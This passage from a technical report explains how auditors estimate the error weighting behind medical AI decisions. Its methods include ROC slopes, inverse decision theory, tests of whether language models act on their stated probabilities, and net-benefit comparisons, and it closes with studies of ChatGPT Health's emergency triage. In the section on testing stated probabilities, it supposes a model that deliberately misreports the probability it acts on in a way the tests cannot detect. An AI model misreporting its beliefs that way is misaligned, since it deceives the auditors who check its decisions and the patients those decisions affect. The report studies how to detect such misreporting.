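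If the auditor knows the operating point but not the rest of the curve, the range of possible weightings is much wider. An ROC curve normally gets flatter from left to right, so its slope at the operating point must lie between the slopes of two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner to the operating point and one from there to the top right corner. By the formula above, these slopes correspond to thresholds equal to the share of ill people among those flagged (34.4%) and among those not flagged (1.9%). The weighting could therefore be anywhere between about 2 to 1 and 53 to 1. A low sensitivity alone doesn't show that an AI or a radiologist gives missed cases less weight than others do, because they may instead be worse at telling ill people from well ones.

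Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, applied the slope method to radiologists in a large American trial of breast cancer screening, in which 0.59% of the women had cancer. Their preferred estimate is that detecting a cancer is worth 162 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, give or take 14%, which implies a threshold of about 0.6%. The estimate varies with analysis choices such as the rating scale, the length of follow-up and the statistical model of the curve, from a weighting of 66 (a threshold of 1.5%) to 227 (0.4%).

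The slope at the radiologists' operating point was close to 1, and a slope of 1 always gives a threshold equal to the prevalence. If the same radiologists had worked at the same operating point in a population with twice as much cancer, the formula would have given a weighting of about 80 instead of 162. They might have kept that operating point out of habit, with no change in their attitude to missed cancers. *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve* (Abbey, Gallas and colleagues, 2014) therefore warns against applying the American slope to other medical tasks or countries.

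The method assumes that the radiologists had found the best operating point for their own values, which the ROC curve cannot confirm. Fear of lawsuits or a target for the recall rate could have led them to the same point. A sharp bend in the curve would also leave the threshold uncertain, and *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* suggests such a bend for the Dutch radiologists. At the study's cancer rate of about 0.77%, if the slope dropped from 3 to 0.5 at the bend, any threshold from 0.4% to 2.3% would fit.

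An operating point below the ROC curve isn't the best choice under any weighting, because a point on the curve has a higher true-positive rate with no more false positives. Yamin and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, the consumer chatbot that failed to send emergencies to hospital, operated below the curve. They compared its published decisions with a curve based on probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it. A different weighting could move the chatbot along a curve but could not close the gap. But the chatbot's exact configuration was never public, so part of the gap may come from using the wrong curve.

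### When the AI gives only text answers

When a chatbot shows neither a score nor a cutoff, an auditor can use the four steps that Yamin and colleagues follow in both their triage study and their diagnosis study:

1. Describe a case to the model and ask for the probability of illness, without mentioning errors or their costs.
2. Describe the same case in a separate conversation and ask for a decision.
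3. Repeat this for many cases.
4. Fit a logistic curve to find how the chance of acting depends on the stated probability.

The separate conversation stops the first answer from influencing the second. Researchers who study people can't fully avoid this problem, because someone who has just named a probability may adjust their choice to match it.

Step 4 is the method that Mittman and colleagues used to find the risk at which physicians gave heparin, except that the risk now comes from the AI's own answers. The statistical model assumes that the AI compares the expected benefit of acting, pB, with the expected harm, (1 − p)H, and that random noise also affects the choice. If s is the chance of acting and β (beta) is the size of the noise, then:

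ln[s/(1 − s)] = [pB − (1 − p)H] / β

The right-hand side is a straight line, a + bp, with a = −H/β and b = (B + H)/β. As with the physicians, the threshold is −a/b, which equals H/(H + B) because the noise parameter β cancels.

The fitted line gives only H/β and B/β, not B and H themselves. If B, H and β all doubled, every choice would be exactly as likely as before. An AI for which both errors matter a great deal but whose choices are noisy therefore looks the same as one for which both matter little and whose choices are steadier. An auditor can still recover the error weighting B/H, because it is the same in both cases.

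Suppose the fit gives a = −2 and b = 20. Then H/β is 2 and B/β is 18, so the weighting is 9 to 1 and the threshold is 10%. This AI acts on 27% of patients with a stated probability of 5%, half of those at 10%, and 88% of those at 20%. An AI with a = −0.5 and b = 5 has the same weighting and threshold, but acts on 44% of patients at 5% and only 62% at 20%. It applies the weighting so inconsistently that it will miss far more ill people. An auditor should therefore report how steep the curve is as well as where it crosses 50%.

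Yamin and colleagues also check how many of a model's decisions match the rule of acting whenever its stated probability is above its implied threshold. A high match rate can mislead when nearly all the decisions are the same. If an AI sends everyone to hospital, any threshold below its lowest stated probability matches every decision, so the auditor learns only an upper limit on the threshold.

In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues let the models defer instead of deciding. Deferring adds a third loss, D, which is the same whether or not the patient is ill. The expected loss is (1 − p)H for calling a patient ill, pB for calling the patient well, and D for deferring. With H = 1, B = 9 and D = 0.5, the best policy is to call patients well when the probability of illness is below 5.6%, call them ill when it is above 50%, and defer in between. An auditor who looked only at when the AI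 diagnoses illness would find the 50% threshold and wrongly conclude that the errors count equally. Fitting all three choices together recovers both B/H and D/H.

Random errors in the stated probabilities have little effect on the results. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median implied cost ratios changed by at most 1 to 2.5%. Averaging five answers to the same question changed them by less than 2%. Consistent errors in one direction are more serious. If an AI acted at a threshold of 10% but always stated half the probability it acted on, its implied threshold would be 5%, and its weighting would appear to be 19 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

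### Many beliefs fit the same decisions

An auditor who saw only the decisions could not recover the weighting. Suppose an AI flags the 250 highest-risk patients in the running example. It might have assigned the patient at the margin a probability of 10% and used a weighting of 9 to 1, but a probability of 50% with a weighting of 1 to 1, or 2% with 49 to 1, would lead to the same decisions. Any change to the probabilities that keeps the patients in the same order can be offset by a change in the weighting. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem, because the auditor could not tell which explanation is right even with more data of the same kind.

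Inverse decision theory starts from a decision rule and works out which error harms would make it the best one, whereas ordinary decision theory starts from the harms and works out the best rule. Swartz, Cox and colleagues applied the method to cervical cancer screening in *Inverse decision theory*. It often gives a range instead of a single number, and an earlier conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, describes it as a way to find bounds on relative costs. For example, if two yes-or-no tests sort patients into groups with risks of 1, 4, 15 and 40%, and a clinic treats only the two highest-risk groups, its threshold could be anywhere between 4 and 15%, which puts the weighting between 24 to 1 and about 6 to 1.

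Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when such a range narrows to a single value. If a decision maker knows the true probabilities and follows the threshold rule, an observer can identify the threshold as the probability at which the decisions switch.

How many decisions the observer needs depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. To find it within a margin ε (epsilon), with a chance of at most δ (delta) of being wrong, it is enough to observe this many:

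number of decisions = ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

Here d is the density of cases near the threshold, meaning the share of all cases per unit of probability. In the running example, a tenth of the patients have probabilities between 10 and 20%, a range of 0.1, so d is 1. The density is higher just below 10%, but the formula uses the sparser side. Finding a 10% threshold within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 185 decisions. Only 60 patients have probabilities between 50 and 100%, so finding a 50% threshold with the same precision would take about 1,540. These numbers assume a perfectly consistent decision maker, which language models are not.

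If every case is clear-cut, d is zero and no number of decisions is enough to recover the weighting. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so we learn nothing about anyone's values from that decision. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how one weighs public health against freedom of movement. A chatbot that sends every patient with a textbook heart attack to hospital and every patient with a common cold home could have almost any threshold.

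Test sets for medical AI tend to favour cases with a clear right answer, because those are easier to grade. But an auditor who wants to recover a weighting needs borderline cases. The method for text answers makes these easier to use, since it compares an AI's decisions with the AI's own probabilities and doesn't need a correct answer. Yamin and colleagues could therefore include triage cases in which the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department.

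Laidlaw and Russell also consider decision makers who don't use all the information they have. For example, a busy emergency doctor might decide whether to treat for a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who calculates each patient's risk from the full record will see the doctor treat some low-risk patients and send some high-risk ones home. If the observer knows which facts the doctor uses, they can recalculate the risks from those facts alone and look for the risk at which the doctor starts treating. If not, the observer may still be able to work out both the facts and the threshold, but this needs further assumptions and many more decisions. If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data would not determine the threshold.

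Every method needs a source for the probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true risks and that the decision maker acts on them, or on the part of the record they use. An AI may be wrong about the risks, so Yamin and colleagues use the probabilities the AI states, but its decisions may not depend on those probabilities.

### Testing whether stated probabilities guide decisions

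A language model might produce a number when asked for one and then base its decision on something else. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for this, neither of which requires the auditor to know how the model weighs errors.

The first test is whether the stated probability contains everything about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness and recommends treatment for 50 of them. Of those 50, 20 turn out to be ill, compared with 10 of the other 50. If the model had been acting only on the 30%, its choice of whom to treat would have been noise, and the two groups would have had the same illness rate on average. The model must therefore have used information that its stated probability left out. A model can pass this test with badly calibrated probabilities,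 because the test compares the two groups with each other and not with the 30%.

The second test is whether choices move in step with the stated probability. If the model can only act or not act, the chance of acting must not fall as the probability rises. If there is a third option, such as deferring, it must be possible to score the options so that the average score of the model's choices rises with the probability. Yamin and colleagues sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and find the scoring that maximises the smallest step in average score between neighbouring groups. If a model with two options acts on 5, 20, 45, 70 and 90% of the patients in the five groups, the smallest step is 0.15. A negative result means that no scoring works.

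Both tests are necessary because a model that chose at random and stated random numbers would pass the first. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, its behaviour looks just like that of an almost rational decision maker, who believes the stated probabilities and usually picks the better option, with some noise.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. Two tasks used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used cases generated from an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and they asked the AI models about each case five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

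All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted patients' outcomes from the model's stated probability alone, and then from that probability and the model's decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error, along with the results of the second test.

| Model | Average reduction in error | Tasks with choices clearly in step, out of 4 |
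|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

The reduction in error from knowing the decision varied widely between tasks, averaging 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. It was clearly above zero in 8 of the 16 combinations, and the largest was about 30%, for Llama-4 Scout on diabetes. In the second test, choices clearly moved in the same direction as the probability in nine combinations. Six more were compatible with choices that never moved in the wrong direction. Llama-4 Scout on fever was the only violation, and its largest step in the wrong direction was about one percentage point.

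Noisy answers can make a model fail the first test even if it isn't hiding anything, because its decisions will then contain information that any single answer lacks. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers to the same probability question typically differed by about 10 percentage points, which is a lot when the decision threshold is 10%. Averaging several answers is an easy precaution.

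The first test can also fail because it assumes that each type of error does the same harm to every patient. Suppose a model has a lower threshold for children because a missed illness is more dangerous for them, and the children in the sample are ill more often than adults with the same stated probability. Its decisions would then help predict illness beyond what the stated probability does, even if the model never used the children's higher risk. Yamin and colleagues deliberately rule out such differences, because if the harms could vary freely from patient to patient, some set of harms would explain any decisions. An auditor can partly avoid the problem by testing children and adults separately.

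Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks with and without a given symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models broke this rule considerably more than a conventional statistical model did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. So a model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

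For the stronger models, the stated probability is a usable but imperfect guide to the probability the model acts on. However, passing both tests would not prove that the implied weighting is right. The AI that always states half the probability it acts on would pass them, because its answers keep the cases in order and leave nothing out. Its decisions would look the same as those of an honest AI with a weighting of 19 to 1. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could not detect deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model.

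An auditor could catch a consistent distortion by telling the AI that both errors are equally bad and seeing where its decisions switch. If the AI follows the instruction, it should switch when the probability it acts on is 50%, so a switch at a stated probability of 25% would show that it reports half the probability it acts on. But an AI that reports honestly and only partly adopts the given weighting could also switch at 25%. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would need separate evidence that the AI follows such instructions.

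## Comparing the implied weighting with the endorsed one

An auditor who knows which threshold people endorse and which one an AI acts on can compare the two. The tools described so far fit together into an audit with six steps:

1. Fix the decision and the people it affects.
2. Set the endorsed range of thresholds before seeing any results.
3. Estimate the AI's implied and effective thresholds, with confidence intervals.
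4. Compare them with the endorsed range.
5. Calculate how much net benefit the AI loses at the endorsed threshold.
6. Find the cause of the loss.

The first step has to cover the action, its alternative, the illness and the setting. We saw that a 9-to-1 weighting of untreated illness against needless treatment can lead to a threshold of 3% for ordering a test and 44% for treating without one, so an auditor who confuses the two decisions will wrongly conclude that the implied and endorsed weightings differ.

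The harm of a false alarm depends on the setting, because an unnecessary referral can take a bed that another patient needs. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which tests language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, defines three sets of error penalties for the same cases. The set for places with plenty of room for referrals gives 50 penalty points for treating an emergency patient locally. The set for places with nearly full hospitals gives fewer points for missed emergencies, and 8 points for urgently referring someone who could have stayed. Because the penalties differ, a model could suit one setting and not the other.

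Auditors have to set the range of acceptable thresholds before they see the results, because otherwise they could easily find a threshold to justify almost any AI. For heparin at the Cleveland Clinic, five methods gave thresholds from 0.3% to 5.4%. An auditor who already knew the AI's threshold could pick the method whose result was closest to it.

### System A: good predictions, wrong cutoff

Suppose a hospital's clinicians endorse a threshold of 10% for the 1,000 patients in the running example and consider anything from 5% to 20% reasonable. The hospital uses System A, which assigns the probabilities in the original table but acts only when the probability is 50% or more. It finds 45 of the 100 ill patients and raises 15 false alarms.

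System A's implied threshold is 50%, which weights the two kinds of error 1 to 1. Its effective threshold is also far above the endorsed 10%, since 30% of the patients in the row just below its cutoff are ill. At the endorsed threshold, its net benefit is 0.045 − 0.015/9 = 0.0433. With a cutoff of 10%, the same probabilities would give a net benefit of 0.0678, so the hospital loses 0.0244, or about 24 net cases per 1,000 patients. The next table repeats the calculation at both ends of the endorsed range.

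| Threshold | Net benefit of System A | Attainable with the same probabilities | Loss | Loss in net cases per 1,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0442 | 0.0795 | 0.0353 | 35 (22 to 49) |
| 10% | 0.0433 | 0.0678 | 0.0244 | 24 (12 to 37) |
| 20% | 0.0413 | 0.0525 | 0.0113 | 11 (0.4 to 22) |

Moving the cutoff from 50% to 10% would find 41 more ill people and add 149 false alarms. That is fewer than four false alarms for each extra case found, and the clinicians would accept nine.

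The intervals are for the difference in net benefit between two cutoffs applied to the same patients. Calculating a separate interval for each cutoff and checking whether they overlap would be a mistake. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) explains why by comparing a model with treating everyone. If a sample happens to contain fewer ill people, both net benefits are lower, so the difference between them is more certain than either one.

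### Why an ordinary comparison would pass System A

Researchers usually compare a model with the default strategies of treating everyone and treating no one. Of the 60 people System A flags, 45 (75%) are ill, and of the 940 it doesn't flag, 55 (5.9%) are ill. By Hoessly's event-rate rule, it therefore beats both default strategies at every threshold from 5.9% to 75%. These thresholds include the endorsed one and most of the endorsed range, even though System A's implied weighting makes a missed case no worse than a false alarm.

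When most patients are clearly well and a few are clearly ill, almost any sensible cutoff will beat the default strategies of treating everyone or treating no one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* uses the usual, stricter rule, which is to recommend the model with the highest benefit across a range of thresholds. But this rule covers only the strategies that someone has plotted, and System A with a better cutoff is rarely one of them.

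*Ulnar styloid abduction angle*, which uses an angle between bones to predict a cartilage tear in the wrist, reports that its model beats both defaults at thresholds from about 10 to 85% and says this confirms the model's practical value. Those thresholds range from counting a missed tear as nine times as bad as a false alarm to counting a false alarm as nearly six times as bad as a missed tear. No clinic holds all of these views, so most of the range is irrelevant to whether a particular clinic should use the model.

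An auditor also can't tell from System A's decisions alone which threshold between 5.9% and 75% it used, because a single operating point is compatible with all of them, as we saw with ROC curves. Without its probabilities, the auditor couldn't rule out that System A had a threshold of 10% and was simply bad at recognising the other 55 ill people.

### System B: right cutoff, worse predictions

System B is that kind of AI. It ranks patients less well than System A but is well calibrated and acts at 10%, as the clinicians would want. It finds 70 ill people and raises 240 false alarms, so its net benefit at 10% is 0.07 − 0.24/9 = 0.0433, the same as System A's.

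According to Hoessly, such a tie occurs when the difference in true positives equals the difference in false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t). System B finds 25 more ill people than System A and raises 225 more false alarms. The systems tie because t/(1 − t) is 1/9 here, and 225/9 is 25.

Net benefit alone therefore can't distinguish a wrong weighting from poor information. To separate them, the auditor can calculate the best net benefit that each system's ranking allows at the endorsed threshold, which is the upper envelope described by Millard and colleagues. Any shortfall of the actual net benefit from this best value comes from acting at the wrong point in the ranking. The gap between the best value and the net benefit of a perfect predictor, which finds all 100 ill people with no false alarms, comes from imperfect information.

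| Net cases per 1,000, at a 10% threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Lost to imperfect information | 32.2 | 56.7 |
| Lost to the wrong cutoff | 24.4 | 0 |
| Actual net benefit | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The hospital can recover System A's 24.4 lost net cases by changing one setting, the cutoff. Changing System B's cutoff would make its results worse. System B needs a better model or more information about each patient, such as another blood test. No real system will reach 100, so it is fairer to judge a system's information against a good existing model than against a perfect one. Compared with System A at the right cutoff, System B loses 24.4 net cases because its probabilities are less informative.

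The two systems tie only at a threshold of 10%. At 5%, System B is better (57.4 net cases against 44.2), and at 20%, System A is much better (41.3 against 10.0). The value of an AI's information also depends on the threshold. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives an example of two perfectly calibrated systems that score equally on a standard measure of informativeness, the resolution component of the Brier score. One is better for decisions with a threshold of 25% and the other for decisions with a threshold of 50%. An auditor should therefore judge an AI's information at the endorsed threshold rather than by its AUC or Brier score.

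### Finding the cause

Miscalibration can also make a cutoff wrong. Comparing the implied threshold with the effective one helps distinguish miscalibration from a wrong weighting. Here are four AIs from this report, audited against an endorsed threshold of 10%. The loss is measured against the original probabilities with a 10% cutoff.

| AI | Implied threshold | Effective threshold | Net cases lost per 1,000 | Remedy |
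|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | about 50% | 24.4 | Lower the cutoff |
| AI with halved probabilities, acting at 10% | 10% | about 20% | 4.4 | Recalibrate |
| AI trained on a sample that was half ill, acting at 50% | 50% | about 10% | 0 | Leave the decisions alone |
| System B | 10% | about 10% | 24.4 | Improve the predictions |

The third AI shows why an auditor needs both thresholds. Its inflated probabilities cancel out its high cutoff, but it looks as bad as System A if the auditor checks only the implied threshold. Erratic decisions can also reduce a language model's net benefit, even when both thresholds are right.

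In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that a model calibrated only at the threshold still supports the best decisions there. They also show that miscalibration and poor information can be measured in the same units, so we can tell which does more damage. In public data on hospital patients, a model that predicts death in hospital had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, meaning it better separated those who died from those who survived. But its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients, while there was almost no miscalibration for white patients. Flores and colleagues do not generalise from this result because African American patients made up only about a tenth of the data and about a tenth of patients died.

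### A framework for opioid screening

In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) propose a way to build clinical priorities into model evaluation. They demonstrate it on models that use answers to an American survey to predict whether someone has ever misused prescription opioids. Of the 1,937 people in the test sample, 226 had.

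Two of the three models are the same set of decision trees with different cutoffs. The third, RUSBoost, is trained on samples with equal numbers of people with and without a history of misuse. Washton and Toma calculate the error weightings at which one model overtakes another, by dividing the extra false positives by the extra cases found. The last column below shows the results of this calculation for all three models.

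| Model | True positives | False positives | Missed cases | Best if a missed case is this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, 50% cutoff | 87 | 119 | 139 | under 2.4 |
| RUSBoost | 108 | 170 | 118 | 2.4 to 4.6 |
| Decision trees, 33% cutoff | 116 | 207 | 110 | over 4.6 |

Washton and Toma trained the decision trees to treat a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. But they chose the 33% cutoff to maximise the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value without reference to harm. With the 3-to-1 weighting, the total harm from errors is 537 with this cutoff, 536 with the 50% cutoff and 524 with RUSBoost, so the cutoff they prefer for screening is narrowly the worst of the three options. They exclude RUSBoost because its accuracy was still changing as they added training data.

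Reading the weighting off the 33% cutoff gives 2 to 1, which is also wrong. Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 33% flagged 117 more people. Their scores were all between 33% and 50%, but only 29 of them (25%) had misused opioids, probably because training with unequal costs inflated the scores. If risk rises with the score, people right at the 33% cutoff have a risk below 25%, so the effective weighting is more than 3 to 1.

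The clinical priorities came from five hypothetical experts: an addiction specialist, a primary care physician, an epidemiologist, a quality improvement officer and a patient advocate. Washton and Toma invented the experts' answers to show how the method works, so nobody has yet endorsed these weights. They recommend that anyone using the method recruit a real panel, typically of 7 to 15 people.

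The weights also need converting into a ratio between errors, because they apply to AUC, sensitivity and specificity. In this sample, one more case found raises sensitivity by 1/226, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/1,711. Equal weights on sensitivity and specificity therefore make a missed case about 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The score uses the mean of sensitivity and specificity in place of AUC, so the average of the five profiles is about 10 to 1. Even the setting called "specificity priority" makes a missed case 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

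This explains a result that Washton and Toma present as a sign of robustness. The 33% cutoff came first in all 10,000 random combinations of weights drawn from the range spanned by the five profiles. But every combination in that range weights a missed case at least five times as heavily as a false alarm, and the 33% cutoff is best at any weighting above 4.6 to 1. A real panel asked directly how many false alarms it would accept per case might well have given a lower number, and at 3 to 1 a different cutoff would have come first.

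### How many patients an audit needs

A small number of patients is enough to detect an error as large as System A's. If its probabilities are spread evenly within each row of the table, about 20 of the 1,000 patients have scores between 45 and 55%. If 10 of those 20 are ill, the 95% confidence interval for the effective threshold is about 27 to 73%, which is far from the endorsed range.

Detecting smaller differences requires far more data. To estimate an effective threshold of 10% to within 2 percentage points, the auditor needs outcomes for about 860 patients close to the cutoff. Only about 60 in every 1,000 patients have scores between 8% and 12%, so this would take the records of about 14,000 patients.

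A language model's implied threshold is easier to estimate, because the auditor doesn't need outcomes and can write as many borderline cases as necessary. The loss of net benefit is also easier to estimate than the effective threshold when the cutoff is far off. For System A, all 190 patients with scores between 10% and 50% contribute to the estimate.

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) describes how to choose a study's size based on the decision it has to inform. The researcher specifies how uncertain the model's performance is, then calculates the probability that a study of a given size will identify the best strategy. An auditor could include keeping the present cutoff and moving it to 10% among the strategies. A study large enough to choose between these two may still be too small to estimate the AI's threshold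 precisely.

### When the endorsed range is wide

The confidence interval for the AI's threshold may lie inside the endorsed range, outside it, or across its edge. If the estimated threshold is 18% with an interval of 12 to 26%, and the endorsed range is 5 to 20%, the auditor can't tell whether the AI's threshold is within the range and should collect more borderline cases before deciding.

Even an AI with a cutoff well inside the endorsed range may serve some people badly. The table shows the net cases lost per 1,000 patients for three versions of the running example's AI, all with cutoffs in that range.

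| AI's cutoff | Loss for people with a 5% threshold | With a 10% threshold | With a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 3.3 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 11.6 | 4.4 | 0 |

The AI with a 5% cutoff loses almost as many net cases for people with a 20% threshold as System A does for people with a 10% threshold. This comparison assumes that finding a case is worth the same to both groups, which may not be true. It would be odd to fail System A and pass the other AI just because 5% is within the range.

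A better test sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and applies it across the whole range. If the hospital will tolerate a loss of 10 net cases per 1,000, only the 10% cutoff passes. This also prevents a vague endorsement from making the audit easier. A wider range lets more cutoffs pass the simple test, but under this one each cutoff must keep the loss acceptable for more people.

### When to repeat the audit

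An AI's weighting can change without announcement. Yamin and colleagues found that a language model's default weighting varies between models and between levels of reasoning effort within a model. A hospital should therefore repeat the audit when the vendor updates the model or someone changes its settings. The auditor can keep the original cases and re-estimate the implied threshold on the day of the update. Re-estimating the effective threshold takes longer because it requires new outcomes.

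The patients can change too. Suppose that the illness becomes half as common, so that the prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, but ill people have the same symptoms as before and so do well people. Flores and colleagues give the correction for this case, which in terms of odds is:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence / odds at the old prevalence)

The odds of illness fall from 1/9 to 1/19. A patient with a score of 10% used to have odds of 1/9 and now has odds of (1/9) × (9/19) = 1/19, a risk of 5%. An AI that still acts at a score of 10% now has an effective weighting of 19 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, even though nobody has changed the AI. To keep the effective threshold at 10%, the hospital would have to raise the cutoff to a score of 19%.

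This correction would be wrong if the prevalence had fallen because the hospital was now seeing younger patients and the AI already took age into account. Each patient's score would still be right, so the cutoff should stay where it is. The auditor has to find out why the prevalence changed, or collect enough new outcomes near the cutoff to check whether patients who score 10% still have a 10% risk.

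Those outcomes may be hard to get once the AI is in use. Doctors will investigate the patients it flags and may never learn that some of the others were ill. The unflagged patients then look healthier than they are, which hides the errors that an AI like System A makes. A hospital can guard against this by following up a random sample of unflagged patients.

The endorsed range also needs revisiting over time. A safer treatment makes a false alarm less harmful, which lowers the threshold that people should accept. An AI that passed the audit last year could then fail it this year, even if its decisions are the same.

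## Emergency triage by language models

So far, researchers have applied these methods most fully to emergency triage, the decision about who needs an emergency department at once. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers consumers' health questions. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in the first days after the launch and found that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, giving advice less urgent than the patient needed. Other researchers have since debated whether the chatbot failed to recognise these emergencies, struck the wrong balance between missed emergencies and false alarms, or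 gave sound advice that the test scored as wrong.

### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They gave the chatbot each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a misleading opinion (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

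Three physicians had set the correct answers beforehand. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level of urgency, with these results:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
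| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The chatbot assigned level C to all 33 under-triaged emergencies. In the other half of the vignettes, the "edge cases", the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. When they accepted both C and D, the chatbot chose C 72.7% of the time.

The chatbot also had a safety banner that linked to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal laboratory results. Across seven such scenarios, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had thought of a method and in 23 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. Any threshold on suicide risk would make the banner more common as risk rises, so changing the threshold by reweighting errors would not fix this.

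### Sixty-four answers from four vignettes

The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the 64 emergency answers came from four vignettes, each presented 16 times. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Emergency vignette | Answers that were under-triaged |
|---|---|
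| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Answers to the same vignette tend to agree, so we should calculate the confidence interval for the under-triage rate by resampling whole vignettes instead of single answers. This gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 88%, compared with about 39 to 64% if we treated the 64 answers as independent. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because the four vignettes cover only two illnesses.

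Before publication, an anonymous reviewer wrote in the study's *Peer Review File* that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded that the emergency sample was small, but replied that the failures were unambiguous. They also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, and the chatbot got all 128 answers right. Including these answers lowers the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192), although OpenAI may have updated the chatbot between the two rounds.

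The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but much better evidence that it consistently mishandled one asthma attack. The chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, called this an early sign of poor ventilation, and still advised waiting a day or two to see a doctor.

The small number of vignettes also limits comparisons between products. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. It under-triaged the emergency in 8 of 64 answers (12.5%). All 8 were answers to symptom-only versions, so a single vignette could account for all of them.

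### Good ranking, different operating points

In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues reanalysed the test as a decision problem by reducing its four levels to a choice between sending someone to the emergency department or not. They asked six language models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a yes-or-no decision. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 18 configurations.

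Their main analysis leaves out the 384 answers to edge cases between C and D. This leaves 576 cases, of which 64 are emergencies. The models' stated probabilities ranked these cases very well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 0.99. Their decisions differed much more from those of ChatGPT Health:

| | Emergencies sent to the emergency department | Others sent there |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | about 10% |
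| Other model families, no weighting stated | 94 to 100% | 12 to 28% |

We can use these figures to work out who would prefer the other models. Suppose one of them had the worst figure in each range, catching 94% of emergencies and sending 28% of non-emergencies to emergency care. It would catch 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and raise about 93 more false alarms. It would be the better choice for anyone who considers a missed emergency more than 3.2 times as bad as a needless visit.

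Nearly all of ChatGPT Health's false alarms involved patients who needed to see a doctor within two days, or for whom the physicians accepted either a visit within two days or an appointment within weeks. It never sent a patient who should have stayed at home to the emergency department. A needless visit by someone with new chest pain is less wasteful than one by someone with a sore throat, so people may reasonably accept more false alarms on this test than they would among all the chatbot's users.

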